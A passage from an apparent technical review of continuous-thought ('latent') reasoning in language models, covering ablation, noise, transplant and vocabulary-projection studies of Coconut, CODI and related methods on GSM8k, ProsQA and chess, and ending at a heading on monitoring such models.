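| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On ProsQA, Coconut almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. The results on ProntoQA, the simpler logic dataset, were similar. On GSM8k, GPT-2 with Coconut needed about four thoughts, while Llama needed between one and two.

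Written reasoning needs nearly all of its steps partly because a written solution usually states the answer only in its last equation. The test also measures whether an answer has stopped changing, not whether it is correct. A thought might make the correct answer more probable without changing the model's first choice. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for this and found that on the logic tasks, the final answer's probability was already close to 1 with no thoughts.

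They also kept all six positions but replaced each thought with the average thought at that position across other problems. An average has roughly the right form but no information about the current problem. On the two logic datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8k with GPT-2, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI.

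Replacing the thoughts lowers the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2 by 26 points, from 33.1% to about 7%. This is less than half the 16.8% that GPT-2 reaches when trained to answer immediately, because the Coconut model had learned to rely on its thoughts and lost some of its ability to answer without them. The drop therefore measures how much a particular model depends on its thoughts. It can be far larger than the benefit of training with thoughts, which was only ten points over pause tokens.

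### One model with three ways of answering

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three modes: immediately, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. This let them compare reasoning methods without differences in training, because all three modes use the same weights and training problems. Special tokens after the question select the mode, and the training loss adds up the errors in all three.

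| Accuracy, % | GSM8k: immediate | GSM8k: latent | GSM8k: written | ProsQA: immediate | ProsQA: latent | ProsQA: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

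On ProsQA, latent reasoning always scored within 0.4 points of answering immediately, because immediate answers had improved. GPT-2 scored 76.0% when it trained only on questions and answers, but 94.2% when it also trained on written steps and Coconut's curriculum. The extra training evidently taught it to solve these problems without written or latent steps.

The GSM8k results are harder to interpret. With GPT-2, Coconut's latent mode scored 0.3 points lower than answering immediately, and with Llama it scored 0.9 points higher, so the thoughts seem to have added almost nothing. Yet in the early-stopping test on the same dataset, GPT-2 needed about four of its six thoughts.

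The two tests used different models, and the latent mode was much weaker in the three-mode one. On GPT-2 it scored 22.1%, compared with 33.1% for Coconut trained alone, while the accuracy of immediate answers rose from 16.8% to 22.4%. About two thirds of the disappearance of the gap between the two modes comes from latent reasoning getting worse, and a third from immediate answers getting better. The 22.1% is also close to the 21.6% that Hao and colleagues got from the curriculum with no thoughts, so the three-mode model seems not to have learned to make much use of its thoughts. Practice at answering immediately may have given it an easier route to the answer, or the three tasks may have competed for the capacity of a small model.

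CODI shows the same problem on a larger scale. On Llama, its latent mode fell from 56.0% when trained alone to 33.7% when trained jointly. Cywiński and colleagues, who devised the three-mode test in 2025, got 41.6% from the same combination, 4.9 points above immediate answers, so the outcome on GSM8k depends heavily on how well joint training goes. These results show that thoughts can add nothing when a model has learned another way to answer, but not that they added nothing in the models trained to use them. Running the early-stopping test on the three-mode models would help settle this, because answers already fixed before the first thought would mean the models had learned to bypass the loop.

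### The evidence for tree search

Hao and colleagues reported evidence that Coconut's thoughts carry out a search. They stopped the model after one or two thoughts, made it write the next step in words, and measured the probability it gave to each category. But it is hard to see how the thoughts could be carrying out a search if ProsQA answers don't depend on them.

In one problem, the facts link Alex to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows grimpus on a different branch from lempus. A model that had settled on lempus could not have reached rorpus, so Hao and colleagues compare the process to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Across the test set, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought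 and more concentrated after the second. The model also distinguished good candidates from bad ones more sharply near the end of a chain.

These probabilities are for the words the model writes after a thought. The curriculum trained it to write the second step after one thought and the third after two, and any language model spreads its probability over several options when the next word is uncertain. The same pattern could therefore appear even if no search takes place in the thoughts.

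Aswal and colleagues tested this by repeating the measurement on GPT-2 trained with pause tokens, which does not feed hidden states back. As in Coconut, the probability of the correct candidates rose with each additional position and the spread narrowed. They also trained a version of Coconut that still fed hidden states back but drew 30% of its examples from other stages of the curriculum. The pattern then reversed, and the model did worse at the deeper level than at the shallower one. So the pattern seems to come from the curriculum.

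Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the probabilities become so concentrated because the model has already found its final answer before the first thought. In their analysis, that answer was usually the leading candidate at the latent positions. They believe the model would have given it if Hao and colleagues had asked for the answer at that point, rather than for the next step.

At each latent position, *The Illusion of Superposition?* projected the state onto the vocabulary and sorted the names in the problem into four groups: the correct next step, its wrong neighbours, the final answer, and everything else. When GPT-2 reasoned in writing, the correct next step scored highest until the end, whereas in Coconut the final answer scored highest from the start. Removing the thoughts from GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by at most one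 point. These models seem to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from one thought to the next.

The study's small transformers, trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary, behaved differently. The correct next step had the highest probability at the intermediate positions, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share, as a search over several branches would require. Removing the thoughts reduced a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

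Guessing between two candidates would give 50% accuracy, so guessing alone can't explain the 13.8%. This version of training teaches the model to output the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, it may have output a node near the start of the path. The test still shows that the model needed the latent positions, but the size of the drop overstates how much of the search took place there.

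A 12-layer model as wide as GPT-2, trained from scratch, also depended on the vectors fed back to it. Its score fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without them. So having enough layers to solve the problem in one pass doesn't fully explain the shortcut in fine-tuned GPT-2. Training the small models on written solutions first didn't remove the signs of search either. The most likely remaining cause is pretraining on ordinary text, though the two experiments also used different vocabularies and training targets.

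Width also affected how much the thoughts helped. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two wide layers scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while the one with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without. This fits the superposition proofs, which require a separate direction for each node.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* also examined the mixtures of token embeddings in Soft Thinking. On QwQ-32B, replacing a mixture with the embedding of its most likely token hardly changed the model's internal states. The states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The mixtures typically had most of their weight on one token already, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens.

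### Many possible answers on arithmetic

Cui and colleagues looked for parallel search on GSM8k instead, where Coconut does depend on its thoughts. They used GPT-2 trained with their improved schedule, which could finish a solution in writing after any number of thoughts. For each problem, they fixed the first few latent steps, sampled the rest of the solution 100 times, and counted the different answers. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of written steps.

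| Steps fixed | Different answers, latent | Different answers, written | At least one correct, latent | At least one correct, written | Majority correct, latent | Majority correct, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82.3% | 62.2% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 75.7% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

Latent steps left far more answers open than written steps did, and the correct one was more often among them. But the most common answer was no more accurate than with written steps, and after three or five steps it was less accurate. Cui and colleagues point out that in a breadth-first search the number of possibilities should grow as the search goes deeper, whereas here it shrank. They conclude that the model drops some possibilities.

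The number of different answers can shrink even when a model is searching, because a good search discards branches that can't lead to the answer. A large number isn't strong evidence of search either, since a model that has calculated 740 imprecisely might produce 730, 750 and 840 in different samples while following only one line of reasoning. The written baseline also commits to one set of early steps, so its samples were bound to vary less.

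### Removing and transplanting thoughts on arithmetic

Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts, or pause tokens, from their GPT-2 models:

| Accuracy, % | GSM8k, intact | GSM8k, removed | ProsQA, intact | ProsQA, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

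Coconut's 7.7% is close to the roughly 7% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found when they substituted average thoughts. Removing pause tokens lowers the score by only five points, so most of Coconut's drop comes from losing the loop rather than from having fewer positions.

Removing the thoughts from the version with mixed stages raised its accuracy on GSM8k by more than eight points, probably because it wrote out its reasoning instead. Its training kept returning to earlier stages, including some with few or no thoughts, where the model writes the steps. Its 39.1% accuracy without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. Removing thoughts tests whether a model can answer without reasoning only if the model doesn't switch to another kind of reasoning.

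They also used causal tracing, which tests whether a particular set of internal states is enough to restore an answer. Suppose the original problem is 37 × 24 and the model is now reading a different one. The software replaces the hidden states at the six thought positions with those from the original problem. If the output moves back towards 888, those states influence the answer. The score is

1 − (distance after the replacement) / (distance before it),

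where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output probabilities. A score of 1 means that the replacement fully restores the original output, and 0 means that it has no effect.

On ProsQA, replacing the thoughts did not restore the output at all, but replacing the states at the question's tokens restored it strongly. On GSM8k, replacing all six thoughts together restored the output more than replacing any other set of positions in both Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt contained a different question. Replacing a single thought had only a small effect.

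The pause-token model's inputs at those positions are the same for every problem, but replacing the states there in the later layers also restored the output. The model had evidently used attention to collect information about the problem and then worked on it at those positions. So when replacing a state in the middle of the network restores the output, that state may contain information the model computed at that position, not only information from the fed-back vector.

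In another experiment, Aswal and colleagues calculated which directions in each thought most affected the loss, then deleted or amplified them. On GSM8k, deleting those directions made every model worse, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, deleting them did not affect accuracy, but in Coconut and the pause-token model, amplifying them by large factors changed more answers than amplifying random directions.

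Aswal and colleagues argue from this that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and that a model may have ways to use a thought even when it can do without it. That is reasonable, but the amplification went as high as 100 times the normal size. An effect that appears only at such sizes shows that the later layers are sensitive to the vector, but it doesn't show that the vector normally affects the answer. The thoughts on ProsQA also changed so little between steps that copying the previous thought predicted the next one as well as any rule the researchers fitted.

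### Noise and the strength of supervision

Cui and colleagues tested whether models depend more on their thoughts when training gives each thought its own target. They compared Coconut and CODI with two methods that supply such targets, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. CoLaR, developed by Tan and colleagues, trains each thought to match a vector that merges several written tokens, five in these tests.

After the model finished its latent steps and before it wrote its answer, the researchers added random noise to the latent input. For written reasoning, they added the noise to the last token before the answer.

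| Accuracy, % | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.1 to 3.8 | 37.0 to 20.6 | 97.8 to 89.0 | 99.4 to 99.4 |
| CODI | 43.6 to 8.9 | 55.6 to 27.5 | 80.8 to 80.8 | 100 to 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.2 to 7.1 | 56.0 to 10.1 | 80.6 to 75.6 | 100 to 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 18.4 to 2.8 | 25.2 to 3.3 | 77.5 to 46.8 | 98.2 to 60.9 |
| Written steps | 43.6 to 0.1 | 61.7 to 0.0 | 81.0 to 0.0 | 90.6 to 0.4 |

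Cui and colleagues take the remaining accuracy as a sign of shortcuts, ways of answering that bypass the latent steps. On Llama, the methods with targets for each thought lost a larger share of their accuracy on GSM8k. CoLaR was also the only latent method whose accuracy fell sharply on ProsQA.

However, the noise does more than remove information. It has a standard deviation of 100 in every coordinate, so in GPT-2 the noise vector has a length of about 2,770, compared with 24 for the average thought. Llama with written reasoning fell to 0.0% on GSM8k under the noise, though the same model can answer about 30% of these problems without reasoning, so the noise must have disrupted its ability to produce an answer. Coconut on Llama also lost 16 points under the noise, but only 5.8 when Dilgren and Wiegreffe substituted average thoughts. The accuracies before the intervention were similar, so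 the difference probably comes from the size of the noise.

Greater dependence on the thoughts also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. CoLaR relied on its thoughts most, but its 25.2% on GSM8k is lower than Llama-3.2-1B usually scores when it answers immediately. SIM-CoT still bypassed its thoughts on ProsQA despite having training targets for them, losing at most five points. If the model can find the answer while reading the question, a thought can satisfy its training target without the answer depending on it.

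Cui and colleagues propose a trade-off in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves fewer possibilities open. CoLaR fits this description on GPT-2, where it produced an average of 3.2 different answers in 100 samples, compared with 13.0 for CODI and 15.8 for the improved Coconut. On Llama, however, CoLaR produced 7.6, more than CODI's 6.4, so the trade-off may hold only for some models.

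### Larger models change their answers less

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach a more favourable conclusion than the other intervention studies. They applied Coconut and CODI to Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and describe the early thoughts as causal hubs that control the rest of the reasoning. They measured how often each intervention changed the model's answer:

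| Intervention | Answers changed, % |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7 |
| Turn an early thought towards an answer | 21.5 |
| Move an early thought to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1 |
| Use another problem's thoughts | 2.5 |
| Use another problem's written reasoning | 95.0 |

These numbers fit at least as well with a more sceptical reading, in which the model seldom used anything the thoughts contained about the problem. Almost 90% of answers stayed the same when all the thoughts were removed, and keeping the first one made a difference of only two points. Replacing the thoughts with another problem's changed even fewer answers than removing them. The model seems to have needed ordinary vectors in those positions, but it seldom mattered which problem they came from. Written reasoning from another problem changed nearly every answer,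 so the model clearly used the content of written reasoning.

Chang and colleagues argue that the transplanted thoughts carried over the other problem's plan, because 48.3% of transplants pushed the model towards that problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. But we would expect about half of the small shifts to go in that direction even if the thoughts had no consistent effect.

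The targeted edits do show that editing a thought can steer the answer. But both edits use information that the thought may not have contained, such as the direction that favours the correct answer, so they could work even on a vector that the model normally ignores. Edits based on the study's analysis also raised accuracy on three arithmetic datasets by 0.4 to 1.8 points, without changing the model's weights.

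Removing the thoughts can lower accuracy by at most 10.7 points if it changes 10.7% of answers, but Coconut on GPT-2 lost 28 points on GSM8k when Aswal and colleagues removed its thoughts. Model size is a plausible reason for the difference, because a stronger model can solve more problems while reading the question. When Coconut received average thoughts instead of its own, it lost 5.8 points on Llama-3.2-1B and 26.0 on the smaller GPT-2. The training method also matters, since CODI lost 25.0 points on the same Llama model.

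### Thoughts that hardly change from board to board

Training Qwen3-14B to use continuous thoughts in chess succeeded by one measure, but the thoughts contributed almost nothing. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained the model to explain positions and choose moves, then used a Coconut-style curriculum to replace the first two sections of each explanation with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning then penalized illegal moves and false claims of checkmate, and rewarded legal moves according to their quality. It raised the share of legal moves on 100 test positions from 48% to 61%.

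Kshirsagar ran six versions of the model before and after reinforcement learning. A repeat of the unaltered version scored 58% instead of 61%, a difference he attributes to variation between runs on the hardware.

| Input at the four latent positions | Legal moves before, % | Legal moves after, % |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought in every position | 48 | 58 |
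| Random noise of the same length | 48 | 60 |
| Positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with their average or with noise did not hurt performance, so the model wasn't using its thoughts to read the board. With 1,000 positions, the small losses from removing the thoughts or using padding became statistically significant in the model after reinforcement learning, but the average thought and noise still made no detectable difference. The thoughts could not have carried much information about the board anyway, because their average cosine similarity across different boards was 0.992. It was the same before and after reinforcement learning, so the curriculum had already made the thoughts nearly identical.

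A single intervention can be misleading. If only zeros had been tested, the near disappearance of legal moves might have suggested that the thoughts were essential. But the chess model had learned to depend on a vector of a certain length at those positions, and zeros were the only substitute with no length. In the *LatentLens* experiments on Qwen3-4B, which had not been trained with a loop, zeros did little harm, while noise did a great deal.

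Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning improved this model mainly by changing its weights during training. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the model never became good at choosing chess moves. At every stage, it matched the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, on 9% to 10% of positions, about as often as a random legal move would. Checking that a move is legal may also need less step-by-step reasoning than solving a word problem. The study therefore adds a second kind of task in which the content of the vectors doesn't matter, but it doesn't conflict with the drops in performance on GSM8k.

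### Keeping the depth with less content

Another chess experiment comes closer to separating the effect of extra passes from the effect of what the vectors contain. At each latent position, the software sampled one of the model's 20 most likely tokens and fed back that token's embedding. The model still made four passes, each building on the one before, but each input carried no more information than a written token would.

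After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the token version made legal moves on 50% of positions, compared with 61% for the version that fed back whole states. The whole-state version did equally well when an average thought replaced all of its own, so its moves didn't depend on what those thoughts contained, and the 11-point difference must have arisen in training. The token version started from a checkpoint that had trained on whole states, and the switch to tokens immediately lowered its share of legal moves from 48% to 44%. The method that carried gradients through the random choice of token also gives biased estimates.

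The same comparison would be more informative on GSM8k, where replacing the vectors does change the answers. Three models could share one curriculum and the same six positions. The first would use pause tokens, the second would feed back a single chosen token at each step, and the third would feed back whole states. If the second model did better than the first, the gain would come from serial depth, with very little content passed between steps. Any further gain in the third would come from the richer vectors. There is some reason to expect the first gain to be large, because written reasoning passes on only one token at a time and still beats Coconut on GSM8k, though it takes about four times as many steps.

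## What can be read from continuous thoughts

Coconut and CODI lose much of their accuracy on arithmetic when researchers replace their thoughts with average ones, so the thoughts must contain something specific to each problem. To find out what, researchers usually use vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state by the output matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

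### Why the output matrix suits these vectors

Researchers often project hidden states from the middle of a network onto the output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the main weakness of this method is its assumption that the state is in the same space as the vocabulary. A state from a middle layer may hold information in directions that only later layers turn into word scores. Continuous thoughts largely avoid this problem because each one is a final-layer hidden state, the kind of vector that the output matrix was trained to turn into word scores in pretraining. The top token is the one the model would most likely have written in text mode.

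Coconut's loss skips the latent positions, so it doesn't directly train the thoughts to produce high scores for sensible tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore move the thoughts into a form that the output matrix decodes poorly.

CODI adds another complication because researchers project h_t onto the vocabulary, but the model receives h_t only after a two-layer network has transformed it. The network's output depends only on h_t, so it can't add information about the problem. But it can shrink a direction that gave some token a high score, or enlarge one that hardly affected the list of top tokens.

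### What the top ten tokens leave out

The logits are z = W_out h, and W_out has many more rows than columns. If it has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, then

h = (W_outᵀ W_out)⁻¹ W_outᵀ z.

The complete list of logits therefore determines the continuous thought exactly. In the earlier two-token model, logits of 6 and 4 can only come from the state (2, 3). Probabilities can contain slightly less information, since the states (2, 3) and (4, 5) gave the same probabilities.

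The top ten tokens reveal much less about a continuous thought than the full set of logits does. A GPT-2 hidden state has 768 numbers, and ten exact logits give only ten equations. The remaining 758 dimensions are limited only by the requirement that the other 50,000 or so tokens score lower. The ten tokens without their scores reveal even less.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the top ten tokens in their study of Coconut and CODI. For three of their four models, those tokens held at least 90% of the probability on the median GSM8k problem, while CODI on Llama-3.2-1B needed 5,000 tokens to reach the same share. But tokens that hold most of the probability may account for little of the vector. The calculation for tied models showed that a state can give one token almost all the probability with only 4% of its squared length along that token's row.

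A token's rank also doesn't show how the next pass will use the vector, because the model's layers weight the vector's directions differently from the output matrix. Aswal and colleagues measured which directions most affect the loss on GSM8k in GPT-2. About 127 of the 768 directions accounted for nearly all of the effect in Coconut, and about 36 did in CODI. The part of each thought in those directions was only about a third as long as the whole thought. A token could therefore rank first mostly because of the other directions, which have little effect on the loss.

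### The crossword problem

One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples comes from Coconut on GPT-2. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The question is how long she spends on them. The written solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. The table shows which of these numbers appear among the top three tokens of each state:

| State | Numbers from the solution |
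|---|---|
| First thought | 3, 10 |
| Second thought | 30 |
| Third thought | None |
| Fourth thought | 5, 8 |
| Fifth thought | 40 |
| Sixth thought | 30 |
| State computed from the sixth thought | 70 |

In this table, 30, 40 and 70 are each the top token in the state where they first appear. The operands come just before the first two results, and 30 appears again for the addition. The model never feeds the last state back, so that state is not a continuous thought. The answer can benefit from the 70 there only if lower layers at that position have already computed it and left it in the cache. Otherwise the model has to do the addition again.

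### Searching for a known solution

To look for such patterns in all 1,194 test problems with usable solutions, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. It checks that the answer is among the top ten tokens where the model writes it, then looks for the operands of the last step in the top ten at earlier positions, then for the operands that produced those, and so on. In the crossword problem, it would look for 30 and 40 before 70, for 10 and 3 before 30, and for 5 and 8 before 40. It ignores the operators, which the projections rarely show.

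When Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the dataset's own solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the search take operands from the question raised it to 93%. With both allowances, the search found a solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers from Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B and from CODI on both models. Without operands from the question, it found one for only 8% to 17% of those answers, because these models' thoughts usually show results but not the numbers used to compute them.

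Taking operands from the question makes the test much easier. In a two-step problem that the model answered correctly, the search may have to find only one intermediate number. The search's success rate fell with longer solutions, from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI on GPT-2.

Lists of ten tokens at each of several positions might match many solutions by chance. To check this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. This rules out the possibility that the lists match almost any solution, but another problem's numbers have little reason to appear in them. Wrong solutions built from the same problem's numbers would be a stricter baseline.

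The search also found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one of these problems, Bailey gets a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she started with. The correct answer is 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut's projections showed 40, and then showed 140 more strongly than 60. The model seems to have added the allowance instead of subtracting it, so in this case the projections help locate the mistake.

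Some failures of the search come from the method rather than the model. In a problem about crabs, Coconut apparently added three numbers at once and skipped an intermediate sum that every listed solution included. In another problem, it seems to have represented 30% as the token "30", while the written solution used 30/100. Vocabulary projection can only show single tokens, so it also misses any idea or number that needs several tokens.

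### Changing a number in the question

The backward search needs a known solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe designed a second method, forward chaining, for problems without one. It takes the top integer at each latent position as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. The operands can be numbers from the question, earlier results or other high-scoring integers. The method then tests each candidate calculation by changing a number in the question. If the second thought in the crossword problem encodes 10×3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should change its top integer from 30 to 40.

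Each candidate step gets three such tests. The method then works back from the answer to assemble the steps into a solution, which counts as verified only if every step passes the required number of tests. On 460 problems with suitable numbers, it verified a solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass one test, 84% when each had to pass two, and 67% when each had to pass all three.

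A wrong step can pass the lowest standard. In one problem, the top integer was 17 and the question contained 22, 5 and 10. Both 22−5 and 5+22−10 equal 17. The first passed all three tests and the second passed one. Changing the 22 can't distinguish them, because it changes both results by the same amount. The 67% is therefore more reliable evidence, although a correct step can fail if the model miscalculates on the changed question.

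Coconut's rate of verified solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama-3.2-1B than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by at most 8 points between the two models. This fits the earlier evidence that Coconut depends much less on its thoughts when it uses Llama than when it uses GPT-2. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate was up to 62 points lower when the answer was wrong than when it was correct. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model sometimes skips steps and is then more likely to miscalculate.

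### Readable numbers in a model without the loop

Because forward chaining changes the question rather than directly changing the thought, it shows that the number in a thought responds to the question as the proposed step predicts, but not that the answer depends on that number. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore describe the solutions they recover as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer.

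Aswal and colleagues projected the final hidden states of GPT-2 trained with pause tokens onto the vocabulary. The correct intermediate results appeared more often overall than in CODI, although CODI was over 15 points more accurate. A pause-token model never feeds its final states back, and later positions can't attend to them. A final state that decodes to "30" at a pause token therefore can't have affected the answer, though lower layers at the same position may have computed 30 and passed it to later positions through the cache.

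In CODI on GPT-2, readable results tend to alternate with other tokens. Some researchers have inferred from this that the model stores numbers at one step and calculates with them at the next. Aswal and colleagues found similar alternation in a GPT-2 model that was trained only to write out its solutions and then forced to process latent positions. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI's strict alternation disappeared. In every model they tested, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the written steps weakened quickly as the solution went on.

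### Replacing the stored results

Researchers can show that a model uses a number only by changing the vector that holds it. Cywiński and colleagues did this with CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. They filled 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 problems, each with two intermediate results. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 3+5=8 and 8×2=16, and the answer is 8+16=24. Vocabulary projection showed the first intermediate result in the third latent vector and the second in the fifth.

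They then used activation patching, the kind of replacement made in causal tracing. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from problems that had the same intermediate result didn't change accuracy, but using an average from problems with a different result lowered it noticeably. Neither replacement had any effect at the other positions.

They also replaced the fifth vector with one that stood for a different second result, to see whether the answer would change to match. The answer matched the new result much more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often. The question still contained the original numbers, and the model can partly solve these problems while reading them.

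Their last experiment prevented the model from working out the answer directly from the question. They averaged its internal states for the question over 50 versions of each template, which preserved the problem's structure but blurred its numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the normal question. Averaged vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, but vectors from problems with different results didn't help.

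This is the best evidence so far that a trained continuous thought can be a reusable latent. The stored result is specific to the problem, the model uses it, and it still works when transferred to another problem. The stored result is only partly sufficient, since accuracy remained far below normal. The problems were also simple and uniform, and always needed exactly two intermediate results.

### Longer chains of steps

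Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which each step strictly depends on the one before. The model receives a list of numbers x_1, x_2, … and has to compute

s_1 = x_1, s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the intermediate result s_2 is 37. The final step gives 37×6+1 = 223, so the answer is 23. They trained a small three-layer transformer on this task with CODI's method and six thoughts.

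With three inputs, the intermediate result s_2 was readable at all six latent positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. The last input, x_3, was not readable in the thoughts but was readable at the position where the model writes its answer. The thoughts therefore seem to hold s_2, while the model takes x_3 directly from the question and does the last step at the answer.

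Liang and Pan also used two tests to measure which positions the model relies on. In the first, the answer position could attend to the question but to only one of the latent positions and their markers. In the second, they swapped in the hidden states from a problem with the same x_3 but a different s_2, and counted how often the model switched to that problem's answer.

| Position | Accuracy with only this position available, % | Answers switched by the swap, % |
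|---|---|---|
| Begin marker | 4.9 | 90.1 |
| First thought | 87 | 80.1 |
| Second thought | 97 | 71.5 |
| Fifth thought | 47 | 0.5 |
| Sixth thought | 28 | 0 |

The swap at the begin marker has the largest effect because every thought depends on that position. s_2 can still be read from the sixth thought, but swapping it there never switches the answer, because the answer position can read the original value from earlier thoughts. A projection of the sixth thought would therefore show the correct value of s_2, even though the model doesn't need that copy to produce the answer.

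With four inputs, both intermediate results were readable in most training runs. With five or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, even in chains of 31 steps, and giving the model up to 20 thoughts didn't reliably increase that number. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information the task lets the model discard. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 30, so the final answer no longer depends on which of them came before. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge values in this way, and usually at least one of these is near the end of the list.

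If the modulus is a prime number, no input turns different values into the same one, so the answer depends on the whole list. With lists of up to 32 numbers, CODI's accuracy was 8.7% for a modulus of 41, compared with 44.0% for a modulus of 50. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% on both. With the prime modulus, the last intermediate result also stopped being readable in CODI's thoughts. Since CODI mostly failed at the task, this isn't evidence of hidden reasoning. The same pattern appeared in a second task that used arbitrary functions instead of arithmetic. Long chains left no readable results if every function was reversible.

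### Loops trained without written steps

Coconut and CODI are both trained on written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this may be why the models' thoughts are readable. Coconut's thoughts replace steps that the model has already learned to write, and CODI trains the same weights to write the steps as well. Some methods train for readability directly. SIM-CoT trains with a decoder that has to write out a step from each thought, and *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains the reasoning model itself to turn its thoughts into written steps.

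Liang and Pan tested this most directly by removing parts of CODI's training on the 31-step task. The last intermediate result was still readable without the distillation loss, but not when they also removed the teacher task. Training on written steps therefore seems to matter more for readability than the loss that links those steps to the thoughts. But models trained only on answers often fail to learn to use their continuous thoughts, so the model without the teacher task may have stopped computing the intermediate results, or may have computed them in a form that can't be read by projection.

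Intermediate results can also be readable in a model trained without written steps. Liang and Pan trained an ordinary transformer, without continuous thoughts, on final answers only. When the model had three layers, every intermediate result of a five-step problem could be read at the positions of the input numbers, but with five layers almost none could. Training on shorter lists may have helped, because the answer to a short list is an intermediate result of a longer one, and the model would have learned to produce it as an answer.

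Results are less encouraging for larger models pretrained to reason in a loop, although the ones studied so far repeat a block of layers at each position instead of feeding final states back as inputs. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, projected the hidden states of one such model and found evidence against structured step-by-step reasoning. The projections also became less meaningful as depth increased. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) likewise describes the thoughts of this kind of model as hard to interpret, but reports that they encode reward signals. An observer might therefore be able to judge the quality of a line of reasoning even if they can't read its steps.

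Outside arithmetic, it can be hard to tell what a projection means. *Lapras* (2026) describes a language model for time series. In one example, the model's six thoughts project to token distributions with an average entropy equal to that of a uniform distribution over about 22 tokens. The paper interprets this spread as a sign that each thought keeps several continuations open, but the same spread could occur if the output matrix decodes the thoughts poorly.

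The model in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* would be a better test. It learned to solve nearly all of its graph problems without intermediate steps to imitate, so if researchers couldn't read its thoughts, the reason wouldn't be that it had failed at the task. Researchers also know the correct intermediate nodes, so they could look for them in the projections and then swap the thoughts between graphs to see whether the answers change to match.

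## Monitoring models that reason in fed-back states

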